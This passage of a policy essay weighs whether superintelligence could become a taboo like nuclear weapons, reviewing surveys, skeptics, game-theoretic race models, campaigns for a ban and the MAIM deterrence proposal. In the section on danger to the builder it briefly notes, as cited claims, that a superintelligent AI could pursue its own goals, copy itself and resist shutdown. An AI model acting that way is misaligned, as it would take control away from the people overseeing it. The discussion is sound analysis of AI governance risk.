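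Public surveys also don't measure the views of the people who would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Logan (2025), in *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, ran parallel experiments on the US public and on a group of American military officers and strategists. The military group was significantly more reluctant to use nuclear weapons, and members of the public who knew more about the weapons, or cared more about the issue, answered more like that group. This is reassuring about the people who would advise a president, but it doesn't establish that they have internalized a taboo. Their reluctance may also come from a clearer idea of how badly a nuclear war could go.

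Public surveys are relevant to leaders' decisions in one way, because leaders may hold back if they expect public opposition. Eisenhower believed that about half of Americans opposed his nuclear policy, and that belief helped to restrain him. A president today with a plausible military reason to use nuclear weapons might expect a serious backlash if Allison and colleagues are right. If *Atomic Aversion* and the Iran experiment are right, the president might expect majority support, and restraint would depend much more on the president's own convictions and on advisers like those Logan surveyed.

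## The view that AI cannot acquire a taboo of this kind

Skeptics doubt that people will come to abhor AI as they did gas and the atomic bomb, weapons whose effects on victims they could picture. In their view, AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, with many uses that most people welcome. It requires no rare material that governments could lock away, and the companies and countries that lead in it are admired. Most of these skeptics still want rules for AI, but they expect them to resemble the rules for aircraft or medicines, which penalize people for bad products and careless use without stigmatizing the technology.

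### A technology, not a weapon

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues against copying the non-proliferation regime, the treaties, inspections and export controls that keep most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Weapons matter to governments far more than any other use of nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy, and fears about weapons affect even debates about power stations. AI has no single dominant use like that. Most of its military applications will probably be tools such as software that helps officers make decisions, rather than weapons.

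A bomb also requires plutonium or enriched uranium, which few countries can produce. The essay describes the non-proliferation regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that outsiders can't get elsewhere. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, but smugglers, rival manufacturers and more efficient software all weaken control over them. Finally, according to the essay, a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and even a crude bomb transforms its strategic position, whereas the value of AI, like that of engines or machine guns, rises gradually with performance.

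These are good reasons to doubt that governments could deny AI to one another, but a taboo does not work by denying access. Governments stigmatized the use of chlorine as a weapon even though it was never scarce. The gradual rise in AI's value is a bigger problem, because it leaves no obvious point at which a developer has done something forbidden. The essay allows a possible exception for superintelligence, which might give its creator a lasting lead, though it calls the concept ambiguous and unproven. Superintelligence is therefore the only kind of AI for which this argument leaves room for a clear line between permitted and forbidden development.

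In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre compare a ban on all military AI to 19th-century states declaring "No industrialization". They reviewed past attempts to limit weapons and found that military value usually outweighs how horrible a weapon seems, which is close to the older argument that states give up only weapons that work poorly. Many armed forces expect AI to change warfare, so by this reasoning they would resist giving it up even if the public came to find it repellent.

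Military value doesn't explain everything, though. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a longer report by the same two researchers for the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that gas would still be useful to armies. The threat alone forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and aim. The report also finds little logic in which weapons people condemn. For example, governments have banned lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, though it is not obvious why being blinded is worse than being killed.

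Lamberth and Scharre expect bans on a few specific military uses of AI but not on the technology itself, much as happened with industrialization. Governments could never have banned industrialization, but they did try to restrict some of its products, including gas shells, expanding bullets and submarines. Between 1868 and 1938 the leading military powers met more than 15 times to discuss such limits, with modest results. Lamberth and Scharre add that simple, absolute bans have lasted better in wartime than rules with exceptions, partly because such bans make it easier to stigmatize a weapon.

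A different objection is that it's too early for such a taboo. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, has compared restricting superintelligence now to banning jet engines in 1920. No jet aircraft flew until 1939, and nobody in 1920 could have known what would make one dangerous or safe. Alfred Mahan made a similar argument about gas shells in 1899.

The record of early bans is mixed. In 1907 governments prohibited the bombing of "undefended" cities, without foreseeing that air defenses would do little to protect any city. But preemptive bans on blinding lasers and on nuclear weapons in space have held so far, and Lamberth and Scharre suggest that armed forces find it easier to give up a weapon they don't yet rely on. LeCun's comparison also depends on superintelligence being as far off as the jet was in 1920, and on it turning out equally well, since a ban on jet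 engines looks foolish today largely because jets proved so useful.

### AI as normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed the most influential version of the skeptical view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They consider AI important but "normal," as electricity and the internet are. They mean that it is a tool people can keep under control without drastic new policies, and that it will change society over decades. New methods may arrive quickly, but businesses then need time to turn them into products, and users need time to reorganize their work. Factories, for example, gained little from electricity until nearly 40 years after the first central power station.

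If they are right, there is little for a taboo to forbid. They regard superintelligence as "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They also call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its developers' or users' intentions with disastrous results, a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is above zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements resolved the uncertainty. They consider nuclear war different because everyone knows it could happen.

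Narayanan and Kapoor also see no straightforward reason for countries to race each other into unsafe uses of AI, because most of the harm from accidents would fall on the careless country. They prefer to compare this kind of risk with that of nuclear power, which never had an arms race like the one in nuclear weapons. They set military AI aside because they think it needs separate analysis, so their argument has little bearing on norms against automated nuclear launch or machines that choose human targets. They note that nuclear power provoked a backlash in many countries that is widely thought to have held it back severely. A useful civilian technology can evidently acquire a stigma, then, which is awkward for other skeptics.

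In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that enforcing nuclear non-proliferation took decades of diplomacy, constant inspection and sometimes military force, and that it worked as well as it did because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and they estimate that rivals can match the best models within months. To stop the spread, a government would have to license models, ban the publication of weights and perhaps control what researchers publish or where they travel. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather build resilience, meaning defenses that limit the damage whoever has the technology, such as fixing software flaws in hospitals or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

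Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is against coercion. An internalized norm would need less of the surveillance and licensing that worry them, because people would restrain themselves. But one objection in their earlier essay also applies to norms. They expect no consensus on AI risk because experts disagree about it so deeply, and they think a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people reject. A taboo requires even wider agreement than a law does, since a law can bind people who think it is mistaken.

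*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes the claim that caution slows the adoption of AI. It gives the example of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. X took Grok down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people went on asking it questions. This counts against the idea that companies will be careful. It also gives little reason to expect a taboo, since a scandal that disgusted many people did not put users off for long.

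Narayanan has since qualified his view. In a July 2026 lecture, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he defended the normal-technology framework "unless and until" the pattern breaks, for example through recursive self-improvement, a possibility he said people should take seriously. In October he was still arguing that AI is a normal technology, on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). The qualification matters because the broadest proposals for AI restraint target such a break. Someone could accept that chatbots and medical software are normal technology and still think that recursive self-improvement should be off-limits.

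### How AI compares with earlier weapons

In *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), the technology consultant Ali Dasdan is even more pessimistic about restraint, though he starts from nearly opposite premises. He takes the danger from advanced AI seriously but thinks competition will prevent anyone from avoiding it. He compares AI with earlier weapons on eight dimensions and finds it worst on all of them.

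| Dimension | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Limited, military only | High, military only | Extreme, military and economic |
| Civilian and military uses | Partly separable | Separable by level of enrichment | Inseparable |
| Verification | Observable facilities | Observable materials | Unobservable software |
| Cost to reputation | High (taboo) | High (stigma) | Low (prestige) |
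| Barriers to entry | Moderate | Very high | Low |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | Conventional weapons | None |
| Time available | Decades | Decades | Years |
| Motives | Military only | Military only | Military and economic together |

The table is a useful checklist, but it exaggerates the contrast. Three of its rows (strategic value, civilian uses and motives) mostly make the same point, that AI is valuable in both war and business. The row on verification groups biological weapons with chemical ones, even though Dasdan cites research that found the Biological Weapons Convention largely ineffective because of verification failures.

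The row on reputation bears most directly on taboos, and its deeper problem is that it compares AI today with chemical and nuclear weapons after their taboos had formed. In 1945, when most Americans approved of the atomic bombings, the accurate entry for nuclear weapons would have been "prestige". Disgrace resulted from the process Tannenwald and Price describe and was not needed to start it. AI's present prestige shows that it has no taboo now, but is much weaker evidence about whether it could acquire one.

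The table also compares the whole of AI with particular weapons. The results would be different for a single act, such as letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. That act has no civilian use, only nine governments could commit it, and a human officer is an obvious substitute. Verification would still be poor because, as Lamberth and Scharre note, a rival probably couldn't observe what role AI plays in another country's nuclear command. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, agree that nothing in an AI system separates peaceful from harmful uses, since a model that helps design drugs could also help make a nerve agent. But they argue that governments can limit their behavior even when they can't contain a technology. The Outer Space Treaty, for example, lets countries develop powerful space technology but forbids them to place nuclear weapons in orbit.

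Most of the table's entries still apply to superintelligence. It would have enormous economic and military value, and a country that gave it up would have no equivalent substitute.

### Is advancing always the best move?

Dasdan's central argument is that each company or country does best by advancing, whatever the others do. If its rivals hold back, it can take a decisive lead, and if they advance, it has to keep up or become irrelevant. Everyone would prefer that all held back, but nobody can stop alone.

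The prisoner's dilemma shows how this works. If two states both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one advances, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both advance, each gets 1, because they have spent heavily and neither has gained a lead. A state does better by advancing whether it expects its rival to hold back (5 rather than 3) or to advance (1 rather than 0). Both therefore advance and get 1, when they could have had 3. Since a state's expectations about its rival don't affect its choice, a norm that changed only those expectations would not lead either state to hold back.

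The game so far leaves out the danger that makes people want restraint. Suppose that if either state advances, a disaster occurs with probability *p* and lowers each state's payoff by 10, no matter who caused it. Each state's expected payoff then falls by 10*p* in every outcome except mutual restraint.

| What happens | Payoff with no risk | Payoff with risk *p* | Payoff if *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
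| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| This state advances alone | 5 | 5 − 10*p* | 2 |
| Only the other state advances | 0 | −10*p* | −3 |
| Both advance | 1 | 1 − 10*p* | −2 |

If its rival holds back, a state now gets 3 by holding back too and 5 − 10*p* by advancing, so holding back is better whenever *p* is above 0.2. If its rival advances, a state still does better by advancing too, because it faces the same risk either way. When *p* is above 0.2, the game therefore has two equilibria, or outcomes in which neither state would do better by changing its choice alone. In one both hold back, and in the other both advance.

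A state's best choice now depends heavily on what it expects its rival to do. Holding back leaves it 10*p* − 2 better off than advancing if the rival also holds back, and 1 worse off if the rival advances. Restraint therefore has the higher expected payoff when *q*, the probability that the rival will hold back, is greater than 1/(10*p* − 1). With *p* at 0.21, a state would have to be about 91 percent sure that its rival will hold back. With *p* at 0.3 it would have to be more than 50 percent sure, and with *p* at 0.5 more than 25 percent. A norm can help by giving each state a reason to expect restraint from the other.

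Dasdan's own proof shows that mutual restraint can be stable if advancing is not always the best choice. To show that even the winner would regret the race, he also argues that the risk of catastrophe makes the expected value of winning negative. But in that case, a state whose rivals hold back has no reason to race, which undermines his claim that racing is always the best move.

The result depends on assumptions that could favor either side. In the game above, a second project adds no danger. If each project instead carried its own independent risk of *p*, joining a race would make a disaster considerably more likely. Holding back would then be better whatever the rival did, for any *p* from just above 0.2 to nearly 0.9.

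Prestige and disgrace also change the payoffs. If advancing brought prestige worth 1, the threshold would rise from 0.2 to 0.3. If it brought disgrace worth more than 2, states would hold back even with no risk of disaster. The original game includes neither, so it describes states that have not internalized any norm, and it can't show that they never will.

Mutual restraint depends on the risk that leaders believe in, not the true risk. It is stable only if both put the chance of disaster above 20 percent, so the less worried government decides the outcome. If one leader thinks the chance is 50 percent and the other thinks it is 10 percent, the second will advance, and the first will expect this and advance too. Dasdan admits that his assumption that decision-makers take the risk into account is "more tenuous" than the evidence for the risk itself. Narayanan and Kapoor add that there are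 no similar past events from which to calculate the probability, and that estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Two governments are unlikely to arrive separately at figures above 20 percent. They would need to develop a shared conviction, as the US and Soviet governments partly did after the Cuban missile crisis.

Mutual restraint can also collapse by accident. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany both avoided bombing each other's cities. In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler responded with the Blitz. Lamberth and Scharre also cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that governments mostly obeyed the laws of war when their enemies did, and that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. This reciprocity looks more like the game with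 two equilibria than the one in which everybody always advances.

Dasdan cites the war in Ukraine as evidence for his theory, because both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. But there was no established norm against drones, and two armies already fighting each other are the least likely to show restraint. He says one thing that would prove him wrong is a voluntary and verifiable pause in AI development that lasted at least 12 months and included the major developers. The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause did not lead to one.

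### What the comparison is good for

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University in Sweden, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Replying to skeptics who dismiss such comparisons, she accepts most of the differences they list between AI and nuclear weapons, but finds that researchers use the comparison for purposes that don't require the two technologies to be alike.

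One purpose of the comparison with nuclear weapons is to borrow concepts, such as stability and deterrence, that help people describe how AI rivalry differs from the Cold War. Another is to learn from failures. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority, and the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Some researchers conclude that an AI agreement that locks in one country's advantage will fail for the same reason. The history can also make proposals for international control of AI seem less outlandish, since Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to consider international control of atomic energy before the first bomb had been tested.

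She answers the complaint that the comparison is useless, but she doesn't show that AI could acquire a taboo. She selected works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so it isn't surprising that they treat that history as useful. Most of the lessons she collects concern institutions, strategy and safety rules, and few concern how a weapon becomes disgraceful. She also left out works that argue for extending existing agreements or law to particular applications such as AI-enabled weapons, which are among the uses that skeptics like Lamberth and Scharre think governments might be able to ban. And she counts it as a valuable lesson when the comparison shows that something that worked for nuclear weapons would fail for AI, so a skeptic could accept everything in her review and still say that a taboo would fail for AI.

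## The view that a ban on superintelligence could become a taboo

Some skeptics make an exception for superintelligence, which a growing international campaign wants governments to prohibit. The campaigners mostly ask for laws and treaties, and few talk about taboos. But they argue that building superintelligence would be both wrong and self-destructive, and governments and engineers who came to believe this might hold back without anyone forcing them.

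### The case for prohibition

The campaign's best-known text is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit, released in October 2025. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes it in full. The signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as the former presidential advisers Steve Bannon (Trump) and Susan Rice (Obama).

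A ban on superintelligence would be narrow. FLI wants companies to keep building controllable AI tools for problems in health, energy and education. AI already helps diagnose disease and speed up research, and UNSW BusinessThink's *Putting the regulatory brakes on the AI superintelligence race* points out that none of this required superintelligence. A ban would therefore take away nothing that people now use. Governments made a similar distinction when they outlawed chemical weapons but not the chemical industry.

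Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, has written several essays supporting a ban. The first, *The AI Ban We Need* (Miotti, 2025), appeared with satellite images of the ozone hole, as an example of a global threat that countries stopped by acting together quickly. The ozone treaty is a useful precedent because it restricted a civilian technology. Countries gave up the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer but kept their refrigerators, since manufacturers found substitutes. The substitute for superintelligence would have to be controllable AI tools good enough that governments and companies felt they were giving up little.

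The ban's target may not stay narrow, however. Bengio expects that the most advanced systems could surpass most individuals at most cognitive tasks within a few years. AI that remained legal would then be almost as capable as the AI that was banned. Some lawmakers already want to restrict more than superintelligence. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress to ban superintelligence permanently. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill would also halt work on other advanced AI until a new government department had set rules.

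### Danger to the builder

Most weapons are far more dangerous to the enemy than to the country that builds them. Miotti (2026) argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that superintelligence would be different. A nuclear weapon is a tool, but a superintelligent system would pursue its own objectives, and he sees no technical solution in sight for controlling it. He concludes that no country has an interest in any actor, "including itself", building one. Des Browne, a former British defense secretary, makes the same argument in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. He writes that superintelligent systems could improve themselves, copy themselves and resist a shutdown, none of which nuclear weapons can do.

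A government that accepted this would have a reason to hold back even if nobody threatened to punish it. It might still race if it expected a rival to build the system anyway, as in the two-state game with a shared risk of disaster. But it would prefer that nobody built the system, a preference governments don't usually have about a decisive weapon.

The argument only persuades people who believe superintelligence is dangerous. Browne recalls that before the first atomic test in 1945, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and destroy the planet. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. Browne thinks today's situation is worse, because leading AI scientists have not calculated that the risk is negligible and warn that they know of no way to control a superintelligence. Other experts, including Narayanan and Kapoor, consider the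 risk speculative. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, accepts that some governments may not be convinced and concludes that a treaty would need monitoring and strict enforcement.

Believing that superintelligence is dangerous may not be enough to stop people from building it either. Miotti notes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has repeatedly called superhuman machine intelligence the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, yet describes his company as "before anything else" a superintelligence research company. Someone who expects others to build a dangerous system may decide that the safest course is to build it first. Biological weapons are also a discouraging precedent. Contagious germs can infect the attacker's own people, and most governments joined a ban on biological weapons in the 1970s, but the Soviet Union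 continued a large secret program after signing.

Danger to the builder is also an odd basis for moral disgust, because a company that endangered only its own staff would seem more foolish than wicked, like the drinker in the temperance campaign. The moral objection to superintelligence comes from the danger to everyone else. Anthony Aguirre of FLI complains that none of the developers has asked humanity whether it consents. This objection fits Keck and Sikkink's finding that norms do better when they protect innocent people from bodily harm. It fits less well with their point that a short causal chain helps, because nobody can yet explain how a training run would lead to a death as simply as they can explain how a gas shell chokes a soldier.

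### Nothing yet to give up

Nuclear disarmament would require nine governments to dismantle weapons they have relied on for years. A ban on superintelligence would require almost nobody to give up an established right, since no army relies on superintelligence for defense and no public is used to having it. Governments were in the same position when they renounced gas shells in 1899.

This advantage will not last if development continues. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), published in TIME that September, urges governments not to wait for "another warning shot". Miotti's treaty essay argues that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could make secret development impossible to monitor within a few years. A norm would also be harder to establish once a government or company owned a superintelligent system, because the owner would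 have a strong reason to defend the system's legitimacy. Companies are already spending billions of dollars to reach superintelligence, and their investors may resist a ban almost as strongly as an owner would.

Miotti answers doubts about international cooperation by observing that people once had the same doubts about nuclear non-proliferation, and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But that record shows only that countries with nuclear weapons have not used them. Efforts to stop countries from getting the weapons have been less successful, and nine countries now have them. If superintelligence is as dangerous as Miotti believes, an agreement to ban it would fail if even one country built it.

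The campaigners also disagree about whether the ban should ever end. The Statement's two conditions make it resemble the rules for new medicines, which companies may not sell until they have proved them safe. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and would simply require adequate safety measures. Bengio talks about how to "safely advance toward superintelligence". The writer Yuval Noah Harari, by contrast, calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary", and Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, calls building it immoral. Moore's position is closer to a taboo, since the people who objected to the neutron bomb were not asking for more tests either.

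Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation objects to the first condition, asking how anyone could prove that superintelligence is safe without building it, the Marketing AI Institute reports. He thinks the prohibition would lead governments to set up an official body to build it, and that giving governments sole control of such a powerful technology would be the worst way to develop it. An unconditional taboo would avoid this problem, because no one would be allowed to build superintelligence. But it would probably lose the signatories who want superintelligence eventually, and the coalition's breadth is one of its main strengths. The conditional version can still be useful as a norm, since it puts the burden of proof on the developer.

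### Making the work disgraceful

A separate strategy would not require a treaty, at least at first. In 2023 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller predicted that public anger could make AI research a shameful occupation, and that this might slow the field more than regulation would. He presented this as a forecast and took no position on whether such a backlash would be good, though he said he would probably come to recommend it as a way to reduce extinction risk.

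Miller expects disgrace to affect recruitment first. AI researchers are used to admiration and high pay, so they have little practice coping with contempt. If friends, relatives and potential partners came to see them the way they see arms dealers, many would leave for other well-paid technical work, such as computer games or cybersecurity, and few talented students would replace them.

Many investors already avoid tobacco, weapons and gambling, and Miller thinks they could add AI to the list. Because people treat moral disgrace as contagious, a large technology company that owned an AI laboratory would see its share price fall until it sold or closed the laboratory. Chip suppliers, cloud providers, banks and law firms might refuse to deal with AI companies to protect their own reputations.

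Stigma could also make laws easier to pass and enforce. Miller's example is human cloning, which governments and scientists restricted fairly easily once the public came to see it as wrong in the 1990s. People who regard an activity as evil will report colleagues and neighbors who engage in it, so the state needs fewer inspectors. This is close to what Hurd means by legitimacy, although a researcher who quits to avoid contempt may not have accepted the rule.

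A few people probably do stay out of AI development because they think it is immoral. But the field's leaders have not become outcasts. Governments rarely ask members of a disgraced profession for advice, and Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, briefed the UN Security Council in September 2026, according to Aguirre (2026) in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*.

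Critics of Miller's idea doubt that stigma would reach the right people. He expects outrage over lost jobs, sexual uses of AI and violence to set off the backlash, but the systems responsible for those harms may have little to do with superintelligence. Even if the anger began with superintelligence, the contagion he describes would spread it to ordinary AI. This conflicts with the case for prohibition, which depends on keeping the target narrow. Campaigners would struggle to tell hospitals that their AI software is acceptable while urging banks to shun the company that makes it.

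Disgrace may also drive the more cautious researchers out of AI. Miller observes that people in other stigmatized fields, such as behavior genetics, are unusually stubborn and thick-skinned, because those who minded the hostility left or never joined. In AI, the people most sensitive to moral criticism may also be the most careful about safety. If they left first, the laboratories would be left with people who cared less about it.

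Some of the people whom Miller's strategy would shame are also asking for restraint. In July 2026 more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders warned in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" that they "could be close to automating AI research", as the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* reports. Fortune (2026) reports that they called on the US government to support international work on tools that would let the world "pace" development. They did not yet ask any company to slow down. Tyler Johnston, who founded a group that monitors the AI industry, found the agreement striking because the companies are such bitter rivals.

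Insiders like these know what happens in the laboratories and would have to carry out any slowdown, but they may stop speaking up if the public treats them as villains. Miller thinks people worried about AI have been too polite to the industry, and that ordinary citizens judge it more clearly. He may be right that politeness has achieved little, but the nuclear taboo did not require contempt for physicists. Some of the scientists who built the bomb were among the first to campaign against its use. Campaigners could condemn an act, such as starting a project to build superintelligence, without condemning everyone who works in AI.

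Polarization is another danger. If only one political party treats AI work as shameful, the other may defend it out of loyalty, and researchers would still have people around them who admired their work. Miller, by contrast, lists polarization among the ways a backlash could slow AI. FLI seems to have tried to prevent a partisan split by recruiting signatories from both American parties. In Congress the cause looks more partisan, since Sanders is an independent on the left and Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. The Trump administration, meanwhile, promotes the technology.

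Stigma in one country also does not stop work in another. When a reader suggested that some government would decide it needed advanced AI for its security, Miller replied that the United States was the only significant developer. That claim is harder to defend now. At the UN in September 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France said that every region should develop its own computing power and large language models.

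### How far the norm has spread

In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, the prohibition is still emerging. It has many norm entrepreneurs, including Miotti and Aguirre, and some have unusual authority. Hinton and Bengio helped create modern AI, and Browne, as defense secretary, shared responsibility for Britain's nuclear weapons. Other campaigns want related but different limits. For example, the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments in *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do.

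The main initiatives differ a good deal in what they ask for.

| Initiative | Supporters | Main request |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | More than 800 prominent people | Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and the public agrees |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | More than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders | Build the means to pace AI development |
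| Letter to the British prime minister, September 2026 | More than 70 members of Parliament | Ban superintelligence in Britain and seek an international agreement |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | Keep AI under human control, test it and consider a new institution |
| Kyoto Vision, October 2026 | The United States and 16 other countries | Expand the use of "Super Intelligence" in science |

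Britain has one of the more advanced campaigns. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the letter's signatories came from several parties and included 15 former ministers. They asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue an agreement. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. In June, Miotti counted more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers who had already warned of the danger and called for binding limits, up to a ban.

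No national government has clearly adopted the prohibition. The nearest thing to it is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which leaders signed as the UN General Assembly opened. The leaders want independent testing before companies release models, shared reports of serious incidents and perhaps an international institution that could set standards and help with verification. Aguirre welcomed the leaders' appeals but wanted every country to go further and halt recursive self-improvement.

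If Finnemore and Sikkink's one-third figure applies, about 64 of the UN's 193 members would have to adopt the norm before it reached a tipping point. Only twenty states signed, and they endorsed human control, not a ban. One of them is the Netherlands, home to ASML, the only maker of the machines needed for the most advanced chips, so at least one critical state is sympathetic to some kind of limit. But the United States and China did not sign.

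President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI and promised to "encourage it, not rein it in", as Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports. He also promised to develop AI safely, but unlike the US officials who defended land mines in the 1990s, he didn't treat developing it as something that needed an excuse. At the same meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". According to Euronews' *Killer robots or super intelligence?* (2026), he also warned against letting machines make life-and-death decisions, a danger easier to picture than superintelligence.

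The US government has also begun to use "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, and as a term of praise. IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) describes the Kyoto Vision, in which governments promised to give scientists more access to super intelligence. They also recognized that it was already speeding up research, so they evidently meant existing AI. Germany, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates endorsed both this declaration and the call for human control. If the American usage spreads, campaigners will have trouble stigmatizing the word, much as opponents of "female circumcision" did until they changed the name.

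Campaigners could instead tie their norm to the one that governments already accept. The leaders of twenty countries have agreed that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". If Miotti is right that nobody could control a superintelligent system, building one would break that principle, and a government that had endorsed the principle would have to explain why it allowed the work. The leaders have not drawn this conclusion, and their call neither uses the word "superintelligence" nor demands a ban.

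## The view that restraint must rest on deterrence and monitoring

A government that thinks superintelligence too dangerous to build can't be sure that its rivals agree. Some researchers therefore want restraint to depend on what governments can observe and punish rather than on what they believe. They think states could hold back for a long time if each could watch the others and wreck any attempt to race ahead. In Hurd's terms, this restraint would rest on coercion and self-interest.

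### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They named MAIM after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

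The argument starts from the fear that the only country with superintelligence might quickly invent weapons that overwhelmed everyone else's, and perhaps a way to neutralize their nuclear forces. Its rivals could not rely on its promise to use the system peacefully. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) adds that even its allies would have to worry about it losing control of the system. On this view, powerful states would therefore prefer to sabotage the project before it succeeded.

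They could begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as tampering with a training run, then move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centers. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to discuss this escalation ladder in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war.

The threat works only if each side can see what the other is doing. Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter fully autonomous AI research, an extreme form of recursive self-improvement in which AI systems design their successors with hardly any human involvement. They think states can monitor and disrupt such work today because it requires billions of dollars of hardware in enormous data centers that give off a lot of heat. Most laboratories also have poor security. Spies would supply the information at first, and inspectors might do so later.

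Each side also has to remain vulnerable. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses, since a country that could block a counterattack might feel free to strike first. MAIM similarly requires governments to leave their AI projects vulnerable enough that rivals can stop them.

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that expects sabotage to ruin its AI project has little reason to fund it. This differs from nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, and note that sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody learns who was responsible.

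### Would the threat work?

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, object that a state loses its program whether it gives it up voluntarily or is attacked, so it might as well try to continue.

A simple calculation shows how serious this objection is. Suppose success is worth *V*, an attempt costs *C*, and rivals stop it with probability *s*. The expected value of trying is (1 − *s*)*V* − *C*, and the value of giving up is zero. If *V* is 100 and *C* is 5, a state will try unless its rivals have at least a 95 percent chance of stopping it. To do so, they must detect the project and then sabotage it. If each step is 90 percent likely to work, *s* is only 0.81, and the expected value of trying is 14.

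The threat becomes much stronger if a failed attempt also brings a penalty, such as sanctions or further attacks. In the example, any penalty greater than about 17 would make an attempt not worthwhile. If leaders feared losing control of the technology enough to value success at 20 instead of 100, the same 81 percent chance of failure would deter them without any penalty. Threats and beliefs can therefore reinforce each other, and a government partly persuaded of the danger would need less monitoring.

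Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to spend heavily on protection, and might choose slower and safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it refused to negotiate, its rivals would learn something about its intentions. These benefits are real, but most of them are forms of delay or warning rather than restraint.

Poor information is a harder problem. Rehman and colleagues worry that a government might attack too early because it misjudged its rival's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence creates this danger, with or without MAIM. They are partly right, but a government that has publicly threatened to stop a rival in time may feel more pressure to act on weak evidence.

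In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors an international halt, Barnett and Scher (2025) consider a similar standoff. They expect the standoff to slow AI down without much cooperation, but they rate the risk of war as high. It would remain stable only while rival governments could easily monitor and sabotage each other's projects, so security would have to be weak enough to allow this yet strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model.

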